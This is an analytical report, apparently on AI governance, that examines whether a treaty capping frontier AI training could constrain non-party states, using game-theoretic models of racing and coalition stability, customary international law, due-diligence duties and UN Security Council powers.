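In the first row, the expected loss from disaster is 0.1 × 300 = 30, which leaves 70, and 0.8 × 70 = 56. If the penalty and the lost membership add up to 40, the state builds, because 56 is more than 40. With p at 0.2, the same 40 stops it. With q at 0.4, it would not build even if the penalty and the lost membership added up to zero.

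Military and economic ambitions raise B, and doubt about the risk lowers q. Resentment of the treaty's authors may lower M, because a government that dislikes the rules values membership less.

The state counts only its own loss from a disaster. If the rest of the world would lose 3,000, then building in the first row imposes an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.1 × 3,000 = 240 on other countries, more than four times the builder's expected gain. Those countries would want a treaty, but the builder would still have no reason to join it.

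With these numbers, a state would have to be persuaded that q exceeds one third before it would stop on its own. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences in which 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI outperformed humans at all tasks. A government that adopted the 10 percent figure would be in the first row and would still develop AI.

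The rule leaves out rivals, because it assumes that a state loses nothing by not building. Suppose instead that a state that holds back faces a 20 percent chance that a rival finishes first, and counts that outcome as a loss of 150. If building removes that risk, building is worth another 0.2 × 150 = 30, and the −16 in the last row becomes 14. A government can therefore think AI very dangerous and still build it, because it fears a rival's system more than its own.

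### Barrett's three-member limit

Economists have studied a similar problem in environmental treaties, where each country would like the others to cut pollution while it keeps polluting. This is free-riding, which means benefiting from the safety that others' restraint provides without restraining oneself. In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett showed how severely free-riding can limit a treaty that nobody enforces. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) summarizes his result and the research that followed.

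In this research, a coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Barrett's result is easy to derive for identical states. Suppose each unit of restraint, by any state, adds 1 to every state's payoff, and providing x units subtracts x²/2 from the provider's own payoff. An outsider provides 1 unit, because beyond that point more restraint would reduce its payoff by more than it adds. Members of a coalition of k states choose together to maximize their combined payoff, so each provides k units.

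Now let one member leave. Its own restraint falls from k to 1. Each of the k − 1 remaining members cuts its restraint from k to k − 1, because there is one fewer member to benefit. Total restraint falls by 2(k − 1), and this is what the leaver loses. It saves (k² − 1)/2 in costs. It therefore stays only if

2(k − 1) ≥ (k² − 1)/2

For any coalition of two or more, both sides can be divided by k − 1, which gives 4 ≥ k + 1, so k cannot exceed 3. The total number of states drops out, and the limit is the same for ten states or for two hundred. With ten states the payoffs are:

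| Members, including the state that is deciding | Its payoff if it stays | Its payoff if it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

Each of the ten states would get 50 in a full treaty and 9.5 without one. But any single state would prefer to leave the full treaty, because it would then get 81.5.

Later models relax some of these assumptions, but the problem remains. Grabisch and colleagues report that coalitions are limited to four members when benefits and costs are both quadratic. If states differ, large coalitions can form, but mainly among countries that contribute little to the common good. An AI treaty joined mostly by countries without large data centers would be a similar coalition.

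The result depends heavily on what the others do when a state leaves. In Barrett's model, the remaining members carry on with slightly less restraint. If the whole treaty collapsed instead, the leaver would get 9.5 rather than 81.5, and a treaty of all ten would be stable. But the threat of collapse may not be credible, because the nine remaining members would still get 41.5 each by carrying on and would do much worse if they ended the treaty. Lowering the payoff from leaving can help, and in an example by Grabisch and colleagues it produces a larger stable coalition.

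### When one builder is enough

In Barrett's model, partial restraint still does some good. If nine countries cut their pollution and a tenth does not, the air is cleaner than before. Partial restraint may not help with superintelligence. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, in a defence of MIRI's draft treaty, argues that a single reckless project outside the coalition could cancel out all the benefit of the members' restraint.

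If so, staying out of the treaty is a very different choice from building AI. A state that stays out and builds nothing can free-ride on the members' restraint and does them little harm. A state that builds cannot free-ride in the same way, because it exposes itself to the disaster too. The coalition could tolerate many outsiders that lack the means to build, but perhaps not even one that has the means and doubts the risk.

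The extra risk a state takes on by building AI also depends on how many others are building it. Suppose each project has a 10 percent chance of causing a global disaster, independently of the others. One project means a risk of 10 percent, two mean 19 percent, and ten mean about 65 percent. The first builder adds ten percentage points of risk, but the tenth adds fewer than four. If a disaster means a loss of H = 300 for each state, the first builder faces an extra expected loss of 30 and the tenth about 12. A state that would have held back alone may therefore build once others have started, because its own restraint would no longer reduce the risk much.

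### Racing, restraint or both

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study how two rivals behave when the same disaster would hurt both. They model profit-maximizing firms, but think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Each firm chooses how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), while safety advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds safety, a disaster can happen at any time, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β, where α is larger than β.

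Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In racing, both firms always develop at full speed. In pacing, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader can stop and wait for it. Once the firms are level with each other and with safety, both advance only as fast as safety does. A pattern is an equilibrium if neither firm could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

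The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", which converts the risk of racing into a single constant rate of disaster:

| Effective hazard | What is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not lasting restraint by both firms |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing |

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case between these cutoffs, with a hazard of 0.9. Both firms would prefer pacing, but a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races too. This loss of only about 1.5 percent is enough to keep both firms racing if each expects the other to race.

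Below the lower cutoff, both firms earn more by racing than by pacing, so they would race even if they trusted each other. Outsiders lose, but the firms do not count those losses. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if they did. Faster progress in safety and greater patience also favour restraint.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. In another version of the model, each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a system, some time after building it. A firm can then race unseen and gain a lasting lead before the other responds. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough, while racing by both is an equilibrium whatever the delay. This is a problem for a treaty because members can inspect one another but have no right to inspect a state that never joined.

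The model has only two players, who can develop equally fast, and it has no treaty, sanctions or chip controls. It also gives little reason to expect a state that is behind to hold back, because in the pacing pattern the follower always races until it catches up, even if the leader shows restraint. If a compute cap kept weaker states permanently behind, they would have to hold back more than the follower does in this equilibrium.

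### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more hopeful about cooperation. They argue that the assumptions held by people who want the United States to race to superintelligence are the same ones that make racing disastrous. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

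A rival that expected to be at another state's mercy might attack that state's data centers before the system was ready. If the state finished anyway, it would have to control a system powerful enough to defeat any army, after a race that left little time for safety work. Even if it kept control, the few people in command of the system could dominate their own country, which would defeat the purpose of racing to protect democracy.

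Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing even when it is sure the other will hold back. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Their example gives a state these payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

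If c is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10c and racing is worth 2c + (1 − c), or 1 + c. Restraint is better when c is above one ninth, about 11 percent. With these payoffs, two rivals need very little trust to hold back, and inspections can be far from perfect.

The conclusion depends on the value of racing alone, set here at 2. A government that put it at 9 would need to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival would hold back. Above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and the government does better by racing even if it is certain that its rival will hold back. McBride and Thierer, who expect large benefits from leadership and doubt the catastrophic risks, would presumably choose a high number. Katzke and Futerman show that racing is self-defeating for a state that believes in superintelligence and its dangers. Their argument is weaker against a government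 that expects ordinary military and economic gains. They also think that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because civilian and military uses are so hard to tell apart.

They also give an example in which the United States builds AI because it distrusts China. It believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own system. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it does not, which it considers as bad as losing control. Verification could change the decision by lowering the 20 percent estimate.

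In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, as in the trust dilemma, both firms prefer restraint, but either restraint or racing can persist. In their model, this happens only if the danger is high enough. Trust is also harder to establish among more than two states. Suppose a state faces nine others, thinks each is 90 percent likely to hold back, independently of the rest, and believes that a single racer would undo the benefit of restraint. The chance that all nine hold back is 39 percent. That is enough if the state needs an 11 percent chance to hold back too, but not if it needs 50 percent.

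### Work that moves to non-parties

A treaty could make staying out more attractive. If members ban large training runs, their AI researchers and investors may look for a country that still allows such runs. The MIRI Technical Governance Team considers this a serious problem because so few people can advance frontier AI that even a small number moving could considerably help a state outside the treaty.

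In the decision rule, new researchers raise p, and B may rise as competitors in member states withdraw. For the state with p = 0.2, building was worth 14. If the newcomers raise p to 0.4 and weaker competition raises B to 150, building is worth 0.4 × (150 − 30) = 48. A combined penalty and membership value of 40 would have stopped this state before the treaty displaced any researchers, but it is no longer enough. The coalition may therefore have to increase the pressure on outsiders as it grows.

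No country has yet adopted a cap strict enough to test how many people would move. Researchers can also do only so much without computing power, so a country that attracted fifty leading researchers but could not buy chips might gain little. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

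Companies that stay in member states could suffer too, because they must pay for safety and monitoring. The MIRI team expects less cautious foreign firms to undercut these companies, which would then lobby their governments against joining. Firms in non-member states would lobby as well, because they could make huge profits from a success but would not pay for a disaster that killed everyone. This lobbying could spread reluctance from one government to the next.

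Some of the other harms on the team's list do not require the outsider to build superintelligence at all:

- Members must pay to monitor non-parties. This is most expensive early on, when there are many outsiders and few members to share the cost, and it weighs most on small countries with little intelligence capacity.
- A member could secretly move banned research to a non-party. Even the suspicion of this would damage trust among the members.
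- A model developed outside could be more capable than anything available inside the coalition, so that merely running it would be more dangerous.
- Research outside the coalition on chips and algorithms could reduce the computing power that a dangerous project needs.

The most unstable case is a state that thinks it can finish developing its AI before anyone stops it. Other governments would probably try to sabotage the project. But if they had their own chips and doubted that sabotage would work, they might abandon the treaty and race as well. A single outsider could then cause the treaty to collapse, which the members Barrett describes have strong reasons to avoid.

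### How much time a partial halt would buy

The damage depends partly on how far behind the outsiders are. Later measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models roughly match the six months that Scher and colleagues estimated for a halt by the United States alone. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind.

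The gap then seemed to shrink. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models in a test of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the same model scored 32.2 percent in a UK–US study of hacking ability, against an average of 76.2 percent for top American models, so the size of the gap depends on the skill. In October the state-run China Daily put the gap at about 3 percent of performance in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), but that figure cannot be converted into months. In late November Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind as the United States tightened its controls.

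Even an exact measure of the gap between the leader and a follower would not show how long the follower would need to catch up during a halt. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Most published figures measure the first. If a follower is seven months behind and advances at half the leader's former speed, it needs 14 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. A faster follower could need less than seven months, because it can copy methods that the leader has already shown to work.

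Scher and colleagues' estimate of a couple of years for a joint halt is harder to check, because all these comparisons are between the two countries that would have stopped. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, may have shortened the time. According to Epoch AI, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. A developer in a third country could start from one of these models, but would still need a great many chips to train a better one. Scher and colleagues also leave open how far today's frontier is from superintelligence, so an outsider that caught up might need years more work to reach it, or very little.

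## When a treaty rule becomes law for every state

A treaty cannot impose duties on an outsider without its consent, but the outsider may come to owe the same duties under customary international law. Under Article 38 of the Vienna Convention, the consent rule does not prevent a treaty rule from binding a third state "as a customary rule of international law, recognized as such". Because the duty then comes from custom rather than the treaty, the outsider gets no vote in the treaty's institutions, and a party that withdraws from the treaty still owes the customary duty.

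Customary law would appeal to an AI coalition because it can bind a holdout state without its signature. But custom usually takes years to form, and the states that build frontier AI are well placed to block it.

### Practice and acceptance as law

According to the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), a customary rule exists only if states follow a general practice and accept that practice as law. Lawyers call this acceptance *opinio juris*. Each element needs its own evidence. A practice that states follow without thinking the law requires it is only a habit, and the commission calls a rule that states endorse but do not follow "mere aspiration".

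If no government allowed a training run above 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, for ten years, that might be only weak evidence that the limit had become law for every state. Most governments would have held back because they had no chips, and the treaty's parties because the treaty required it. The commission notes that evidence for a prohibition often consists of states doing nothing, so the question is usually whether they refrain because they think the law requires it. It gives more weight to practice that goes against a state's interests. If a government outside the treaty cancelled a run that it wanted and could afford, and said that international law forbade it, this would be better evidence than inaction by a hundred governments without data centers.

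Companies cannot create customary law, because the commission counts the practice of states and, in some cases, of international organizations, and treats other conduct only as context. Even if every frontier AI company made the same safety pledge, the pledges would not create a customary rule, though national laws that forced companies to keep them could contribute to one.

### The North Sea test

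The leading case on how a treaty rule becomes custom is *North Sea Continental Shelf* (1969), in which West Germany disputed its share of the seabed with Denmark and the Netherlands. Under a 1958 convention, neighbours that could not agree on a boundary had to draw it at equal distances from their coasts, unless special circumstances justified another line. West Germany's coast curves inward, so this method would have left it a small area. West Germany had signed the convention but not ratified it, but its neighbours argued that the method had become custom and so bound West Germany anyway.

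The International Court of Justice rejected the argument by eleven votes to six. It held that a treaty provision must be of a kind that could form the basis of a general rule of law. Little time need pass, but in that time practice must be "extensive and virtually uniform", including among the states whose interests the rule specially affects, and states must act out of a belief in legal duty. A compute cap would at present do even worse than the equidistance rule:

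| Condition | Equidistance in 1969 | A cap of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Could serve as a general rule | Doubtful: it applied only when neighbours failed to agree, and parties could opt out by reservation | Doubtful: the parties could change the number |
| Wide participation, including specially affected states | Too few ratifications | No government has joined |
| Extensive and nearly uniform practice | About fifteen examples | Developers in the United States and China have exceeded it |
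| Belief in a legal duty | No evidence | No evidence |

The court also discounted much of the practice it found. Over half the states concerned were parties to the convention or soon would be, so they were presumably just applying it. Wide membership in a treaty can therefore make custom harder to prove, because fewer outsiders remain whose conduct could show that the rule applies without the treaty.

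A more general principle, such as a ban on building superintelligence before anyone can control it, would meet the court's first condition more easily than a number would. But it would be harder to apply, because governments would disagree about which projects it covered.

Custom can form quickly when no state objects. Judge Manfred Lachs, dissenting in the North Sea case, gave the example of the first satellites, which passed over other countries without permission and met no protest. But that custom gave states a freedom rather than a limit. If the leading AI powers keep training larger models in public and other governments say nothing, their silence could help establish a freedom to train. The commission notes that a failure to protest may be especially significant when a state knows of concrete action that immediately harms its interests. Governments that want a customary limit therefore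 have a reason to object to dangerous projects now, even if they can do nothing else about them.

### Which states frontier AI specially affects

The International Law Commission's 2018 commentary describes specially affected states as those most involved in an activity or most likely to be concerned with the rule. For a rule on shipping, these would include coastal states and states with large merchant fleets. The commission adds that the term does not refer to a state's power.

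The United States and China clearly qualify, since most frontier AI is developed there. States that make essential parts of the supply chain, such as the Netherlands and South Korea, have a reasonable claim too, because a cap would reduce demand for their products.

Countries that are not building superintelligence could also claim to be specially affected, as potential victims. *Specially-Affected States and the Formation of Custom* (Heller, 2018) notes that the United States has used the doctrine to claim that it and other powerful northern states have a privileged role in making custom, although the court has never developed the doctrine systematically. *Specially Affected States and Custom Formation* (Sulaiman, 2025) argues that states of the Global South can use it to strengthen their own voice. If superintelligence could kill everyone, every state is specially affected, and the doctrine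 no longer gives extra weight to the views of the states building it.

This wider reading would help potential victims be heard, but it would not produce a ban on its own. State practice would still have to be nearly uniform, and it would not be if the main AI builders kept building. Opposition from either the United States or China would probably stop a customary cap from forming.

### Persistent objectors and peremptory rules

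Even if such a rule formed, it would not bind a state that had opposed it while it was forming, as long as the state expressed its objection clearly, made it known to other states and maintained it. This exception is called the persistent objector rule. The International Court of Justice took a similar view in a 1951 case between Britain and Norway. Britain argued that a bay could be closed to foreign fishing only if its mouth was no more than ten miles wide. The court found no such general rule and added that it would not have applied to Norway anyway, because Norway had always opposed it.

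A state that stays silent while a rule is forming cannot exempt itself by objecting later. President Trump's opposition to "any form of robust regulation" would probably not qualify as an objection, since it did not address any particular rule of international law. But a government with good lawyers could easily make a proper objection once a rule began to emerge. The legal scholar Jonathan Charney argued in 1985 that objectors seldom hold out for long after other states have accepted a rule. They usually give way under political pressure, but a government racing to build superintelligence might need to hold out for only a few years.

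No state can opt out of a peremptory rule, or *jus cogens*. Article 53 of the Vienna Convention defines this as a rule that the international community of states "as a whole" accepts as allowing no exceptions. Examples include the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and torture. "As a whole" means a very large and representative majority of states, so a few holdouts could not prevent a peremptory ban on superintelligence. But that majority would have to accept both the ban and its peremptory status, and no treaty in force yet contains even an ordinary ban. Under the existing peremptory rules, a government may not use an AI system to commit genocide, for example, but it does not break these rules merely by training a powerful model.

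### Nuclear weapons, landmines and autonomous weapons

The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons shows how states that have a weapon can resist a customary ban on it. At the treaty conference, 122 states voted to adopt it, and it took effect in January 2021. More than seventy states have joined, but none of them has nuclear weapons. On the day of the vote, the United States, Britain and France announced that they did not intend ever to join and would reject any claim that the treaty contributed to customary law. China and Russia joined them in a similar statement in 2018.

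These statements would help the five governments qualify as persistent objectors, but they may not need that status. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found no specific customary ban on nuclear weapons, partly because some states still relied on nuclear deterrence, as some do today. The treaty's supporters can point out that Kazakhstan and Kiribati, both parties, had nuclear tests on their territory and are also specially affected. Their participation strengthens the case that the ban matters to more than the nuclear powers, but it does not make state practice uniform.

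The 1997 landmine convention went further, since many of its parties had owned the weapons and destroyed them. More than 160 states joined, though not the United States, Russia or China. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving because of the threat from Russia. Leaving would not have freed them to use mines if the ban had become customary law, so their decision suggests that they did not think it had. The convention may still have influenced states outside it. The United States used almost no anti-personnel mines in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War, but this was a matter of policy, which a later government could change.

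Governments have made less progress on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control. They have discussed these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which decides by consensus. Before a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiations on a set of rules. The conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding, according to the Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

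*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes in detail how the text changed. Its publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty. A clear majority had backed talks on a binding protocol. By two o'clock on the last night, the draft proposed only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed. Løvold blames the United States as well as Russia for weakening the text.

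The majority's support does not amount to customary law. Governments that ask for new rules are saying what the law should be, and some of them may doubt that existing law already forbids these weapons. They could now negotiate a treaty in another forum without Russia, as states did with landmines, but it would again bind only the states that joined.

Existing law covers part of the subject. *'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias, 2024) notes that the parties to the weapons convention agree that the law of armed conflict applies fully to autonomous weapons. Much of that law, including the ban on indiscriminate attacks, is customary, so it binds every state that uses such weapons, whatever the talks in Geneva produce. The law of armed conflict has far fewer rules about which AI systems a state may develop.

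### Regimes said to hold against all states

Some lawyers have argued that certain treaties, often called objective regimes, can bind outsiders even if their rules have not become customary law. Their usual examples are treaties about particular places, such as the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and bans nuclear explosions there. Its twelve original signatories included all seven states with territorial claims, as well as the United States and the Soviet Union. In Article X, the parties promise to make appropriate efforts, consistent with the UN Charter, to ensure that nobody's activities in Antarctica violate the treaty. Outsiders have mostly respected the treaty, but some disputed its authority. Malaysia criticized it at the United Nations from the early 1980s, before joining in 2011.

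Canal treaties offer weaker support for the idea that a treaty can bind states that did not join. In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice held that Germany had wrongly refused to let the steamship *Wimbledon* through the Kiel Canal, which the Treaty of Versailles had opened to ships of all nations at peace with Germany. But Germany was a party to that treaty, so it had consented to the duty. After Egypt took control of the Suez Canal, it declared in 1957 that it would respect the 1888 convention on free passage, so that declaration can explain its duty.

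The International Court of Justice came closer to the doctrine in 1949, when it held that the fifty founding states of the United Nations, representing the vast majority of the international community, could create an organization whose legal personality non-members had to recognize. The UN could therefore bring a claim against Israel, which was not a member when a UN mediator was killed in Jerusalem. By analogy, a very large AI coalition might create an agency that could bring claims against outsiders. The agency would still have to show that the outsider had broken a rule that bound it, and the 1949 opinion did not give the founders power to impose new duties on non-members.

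The International Law Commission had reason to leave objective regimes out of the Vienna Convention, since consent, custom or long acquiescence can explain most of the examples without a special doctrine. The analogy with AI is also poor, because the main claimants to Antarctica joined the treaty that governs it, while an AI coalition would be trying to regulate data centers in a state that had refused to join.

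### The duty to prevent harm across borders

Non-parties already owe one potentially important duty, which is to take reasonable care to prevent activities on their territory from causing significant harm to other states. An early source is the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which concerned fumes from a Canadian smelter that damaged land in the United States. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may permit its territory to be used in this way when the damage is serious and the evidence clear. In 1949, after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of other states.

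The court set out the environmental version of this duty in its climate change opinion of 23 July 2025, published in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025). The duty arises once there is a risk of significant harm, even if no harm has occurred. Whether a risk counts depends on both the probability and the severity of the harm, so a small chance of disaster can qualify. A state must take more care when the harm is more likely or more serious.

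The standard is due diligence, meaning a state must make a proper effort but need not succeed. According to the court, a state must have laws that cover private companies as well as public bodies, and must monitor compliance and enforce them. It must assess the risks of certain projects in advance and sometimes notify and consult other states. Richer and more capable states must do more. Scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction when there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

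States must also co-operate. The court held that they need not conclude treaties, but must make good-faith efforts to find appropriate forms of collective action. A government could refuse a particular treaty and still meet this duty, but it could not refuse to discuss the problem.

### What the court said about states outside the climate treaties

In paragraph 315 of the opinion, the court said that the customary duties are the same for all states, whether or not they have joined the climate treaties. At present, a non-party's customary duties "find expression, at least in part," in the general practice of states that follow those treaties.

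It then said that a non-party that co-operates with the parties in a way equivalent to membership "may, in certain instances, be considered to fulfil its customary obligations". A non-party that does not co-operate in this way has "the full burden" of proving that its conduct satisfies those obligations.

The court did not say that the treaties bind non-parties. For example, a non-party need not submit the national climate plans that the Paris Agreement requires, but if it takes a different approach, it must show that its policies meet the customary standard. The court also warned that the treaties and custom create independent obligations that do not necessarily overlap, so a state that complies with the treaties may still have further obligations under custom.

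The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* considers the finding significant because countries may withdraw from the climate treaties, as the United States did from the Paris Agreement. Foster's *Stringent due diligence under customary international law* likewise notes that customary law on climate change still binds the United States. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, the court's opinion was unanimous and held that states owe the duty *erga omnes*, to the international community as a whole. A state may therefore be able to complain of a breach even if it has suffered no special damage. But an advisory opinion is not legally binding, and governments can openly disagree with it.

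An AI coalition would have trouble using paragraph 315 in the same way. Nearly every state has joined the main climate treaties, so the court could treat their parties' conduct as evidence of general practice. A treaty among fifty states would provide much weaker evidence. The court also treated the reports of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, as the best available science, but governments have no comparable agreement on the dangers of superintelligence.

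### Whether the duty covers dangerous AI

Coco and Dias argue that states must already use due diligence in developing and deploying AI. They rely on the *Corfu Channel* principle and the broader duty to prevent significant cross-border harm. They answer the objection that this broader duty applies only to the environment by noting that its origins include disputes over weapons, the treatment of foreigners and hostile propaganda. They also cite an International Law Commission rapporteur who denied any intention to limit the subject to ecology. Their examples include disinformation campaigns and tests of AI-powered robots that injure people in another country. They do not discuss superintelligence, but the duty they describe covers even activities with a low probability of disastrous harm.

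The objection still has some force. The court's climate opinion describes a duty to prevent significant harm "to the environment". The commission's 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm cover only activities whose physical consequences create a risk of such harm, and states have not turned those articles into a treaty. A training run uses electricity and chips in one country and, unless something goes wrong, has no harmful physical effect in another.

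That distinction seems less important if an AI system disables power stations or releases a pathogen abroad, because the harm would be physical however the attack began. It would be harder to show that a particular training run created a risk of such harm. The tribunal in the *Trail Smelter* case could study fumes and damaged crops, but a court asked to judge a training run would have to assess a system that did not yet exist.

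Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, try to overcome this uncertainty with the precautionary principle, which holds that states should not delay action against serious or irreversible harm just because the science is incomplete. They argue that the principle now applies well beyond the environment and, together with the human right to life, requires states to regulate the risk that AI will cause human extinction. In support, they cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

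Their case has weaknesses, some of which they acknowledge. They cite a legal scholar who confines the principle to the environment, and a 1998 World Trade Organization ruling that its status outside environmental law was still unsettled. They want to shift the burden of proof so that AI developers must show their products are safe, but concede that this lacks enough international support. The right to life also depends partly on treaties. China has signed the main treaty that protects it, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but has never ratified it, so the consent rule limits that part of the argument too.

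It is also disputed when a state breaches the duty to prevent harm. Coco and Dias think a state does so only after harm has occurred and the state has failed to compensate the victims. Such a rule would not help a coalition worried about extinction, since nobody would be left to claim compensation. Even for smaller disasters, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) finds the law on responsibility and compensation for cross-border AI harm poorly developed.

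The climate opinion, which is more recent than Coco and Dias' chapter, gives the coalition a stronger argument. The court treated risk assessment, notification and consultation as procedural duties distinct from the duty to take preventive measures, and cited its earlier finding that a state that skips a required assessment has not exercised due diligence. If the duty covers AI, a government might therefore breach it before any harm occurred, by letting a company start a dangerous project without examining the risks.

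Suppose that it does cover AI, and that state C, a non-party, plans a run of 10^25 FLOP, ten times the coalition's limit:

| What C does | Likely result under the duty |
|---|---|
| Passes no safety law, assesses nothing and warns nobody | Breach |
| Licenses the developer, commissions a serious assessment that finds little danger, consults other states and proceeds | Compliance, despite exceeding the coalition's limit |
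| Takes the same steps, learns that the developer may lose control of the system and proceeds anyway | Probably breach |
| Says it lacks the expertise to assess the risk | Probably breach, since a state able to host such a run could obtain the expertise |

The duty would therefore require C to be careful, but not to adopt the coalition's cap. C might also use the same argument against the coalition, because the United States and China would owe the same duty for their own AI companies. If the coalition accused C of recklessness while its members ran more capable systems, it would have to show that they took at least as much care as C.

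Getting a court to decide whether an AI treaty rule has become law for every state would be difficult. The International Court of Justice can hear a case against a state only if that state has accepted its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China accepts it in general. The UN General Assembly could instead request an advisory opinion on AI, as it did on climate change, without the consent of the states that develop AI. The court took almost 28 months to answer the climate request, and a developer could train several generations of models in that time.

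## Orders from the UN Security Council

The UN Security Council can impose a treaty duty on a state within days, even if that state has rejected the treaty. The consent rule still holds, because almost every state has joined the United Nations Charter. In Article 25, members "agree to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". A UN member that stays out of an AI treaty has therefore already agreed to obey if the Council orders it to respect the same limits.

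The Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the UN General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Each permanent member can veto an order, and two of them lead in frontier AI.

### What the Charter allows

Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Security Council decides whether a situation threatens the peace, has already broken it or amounts to aggression. If the Council finds any of these, it can use the enforcement powers in Chapter VII. The Charter does not define a threat, and *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), by Security Council Report, a research group that follows the Council, describes these findings as political rather than strictly legal. In 2014, the Council found that the Ebola outbreak in Africa was a threat to peace, so it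 could probably find that a dangerous AI project is one too. But the Council imposed no sanctions over Ebola, and the affected governments wanted its help.

Article 41 lets the Council order measures short of armed force, such as cutting trade or communications. Its list is open-ended, so the Council could also ban sales of AI chips or cloud computing. Article 2(7) keeps the UN out of matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, but it makes an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII, which includes Article 41. A government therefore could not object that its data centers are an internal matter.

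A member's duties under the UN Charter prevail over its duties under any other treaty, according to Article 103. Libya relied on an aviation treaty in 1992 when it refused to hand over two suspects in the Lockerbie airliner bombing. The International Court of Justice declined to protect Libya while the case continued, because the Security Council had ordered Libya to comply and that order appeared to prevail over the treaty. A Council order on AI could similarly override a trade agreement that required one state to keep selling chips to another.

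Article 2(6) of the UN Charter requires the UN to ensure that the few states outside it follow the Charter's principles as far as peace and security require. It is doubtful whether this binds those states, since the Charter is a treaty they have not joined. When the Council ordered sanctions on Rhodesia in 1966, Switzerland, which joined the UN only in 2002, said it was not bound but limited its trade with Rhodesia anyway. The question matters less now that the UN has 193 members. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, has no seat, but the UN treats it as part of China.

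An order needs nine votes in favor and fails if any permanent member votes against it. Article 27 requires the permanent members' "concurring votes", but in practice an abstention does not block a resolution. The article also requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but only on decisions about peaceful settlement. A permanent member can therefore veto sanctions against itself.

### Resolution 1540

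Most of the Security Council's orders concern a particular conflict or country. Its *Resolution 1540 (2004)* is the closest model for an order on AI because it applies to every state and addresses a general danger, the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

The UN Security Council ordered all states to give no support to non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, that try to obtain weapons of mass destruction. States must pass and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring or using these weapons. They must also secure sensitive materials and control their borders and exports. According to Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), issuing this order was faster than the usual treaty process.

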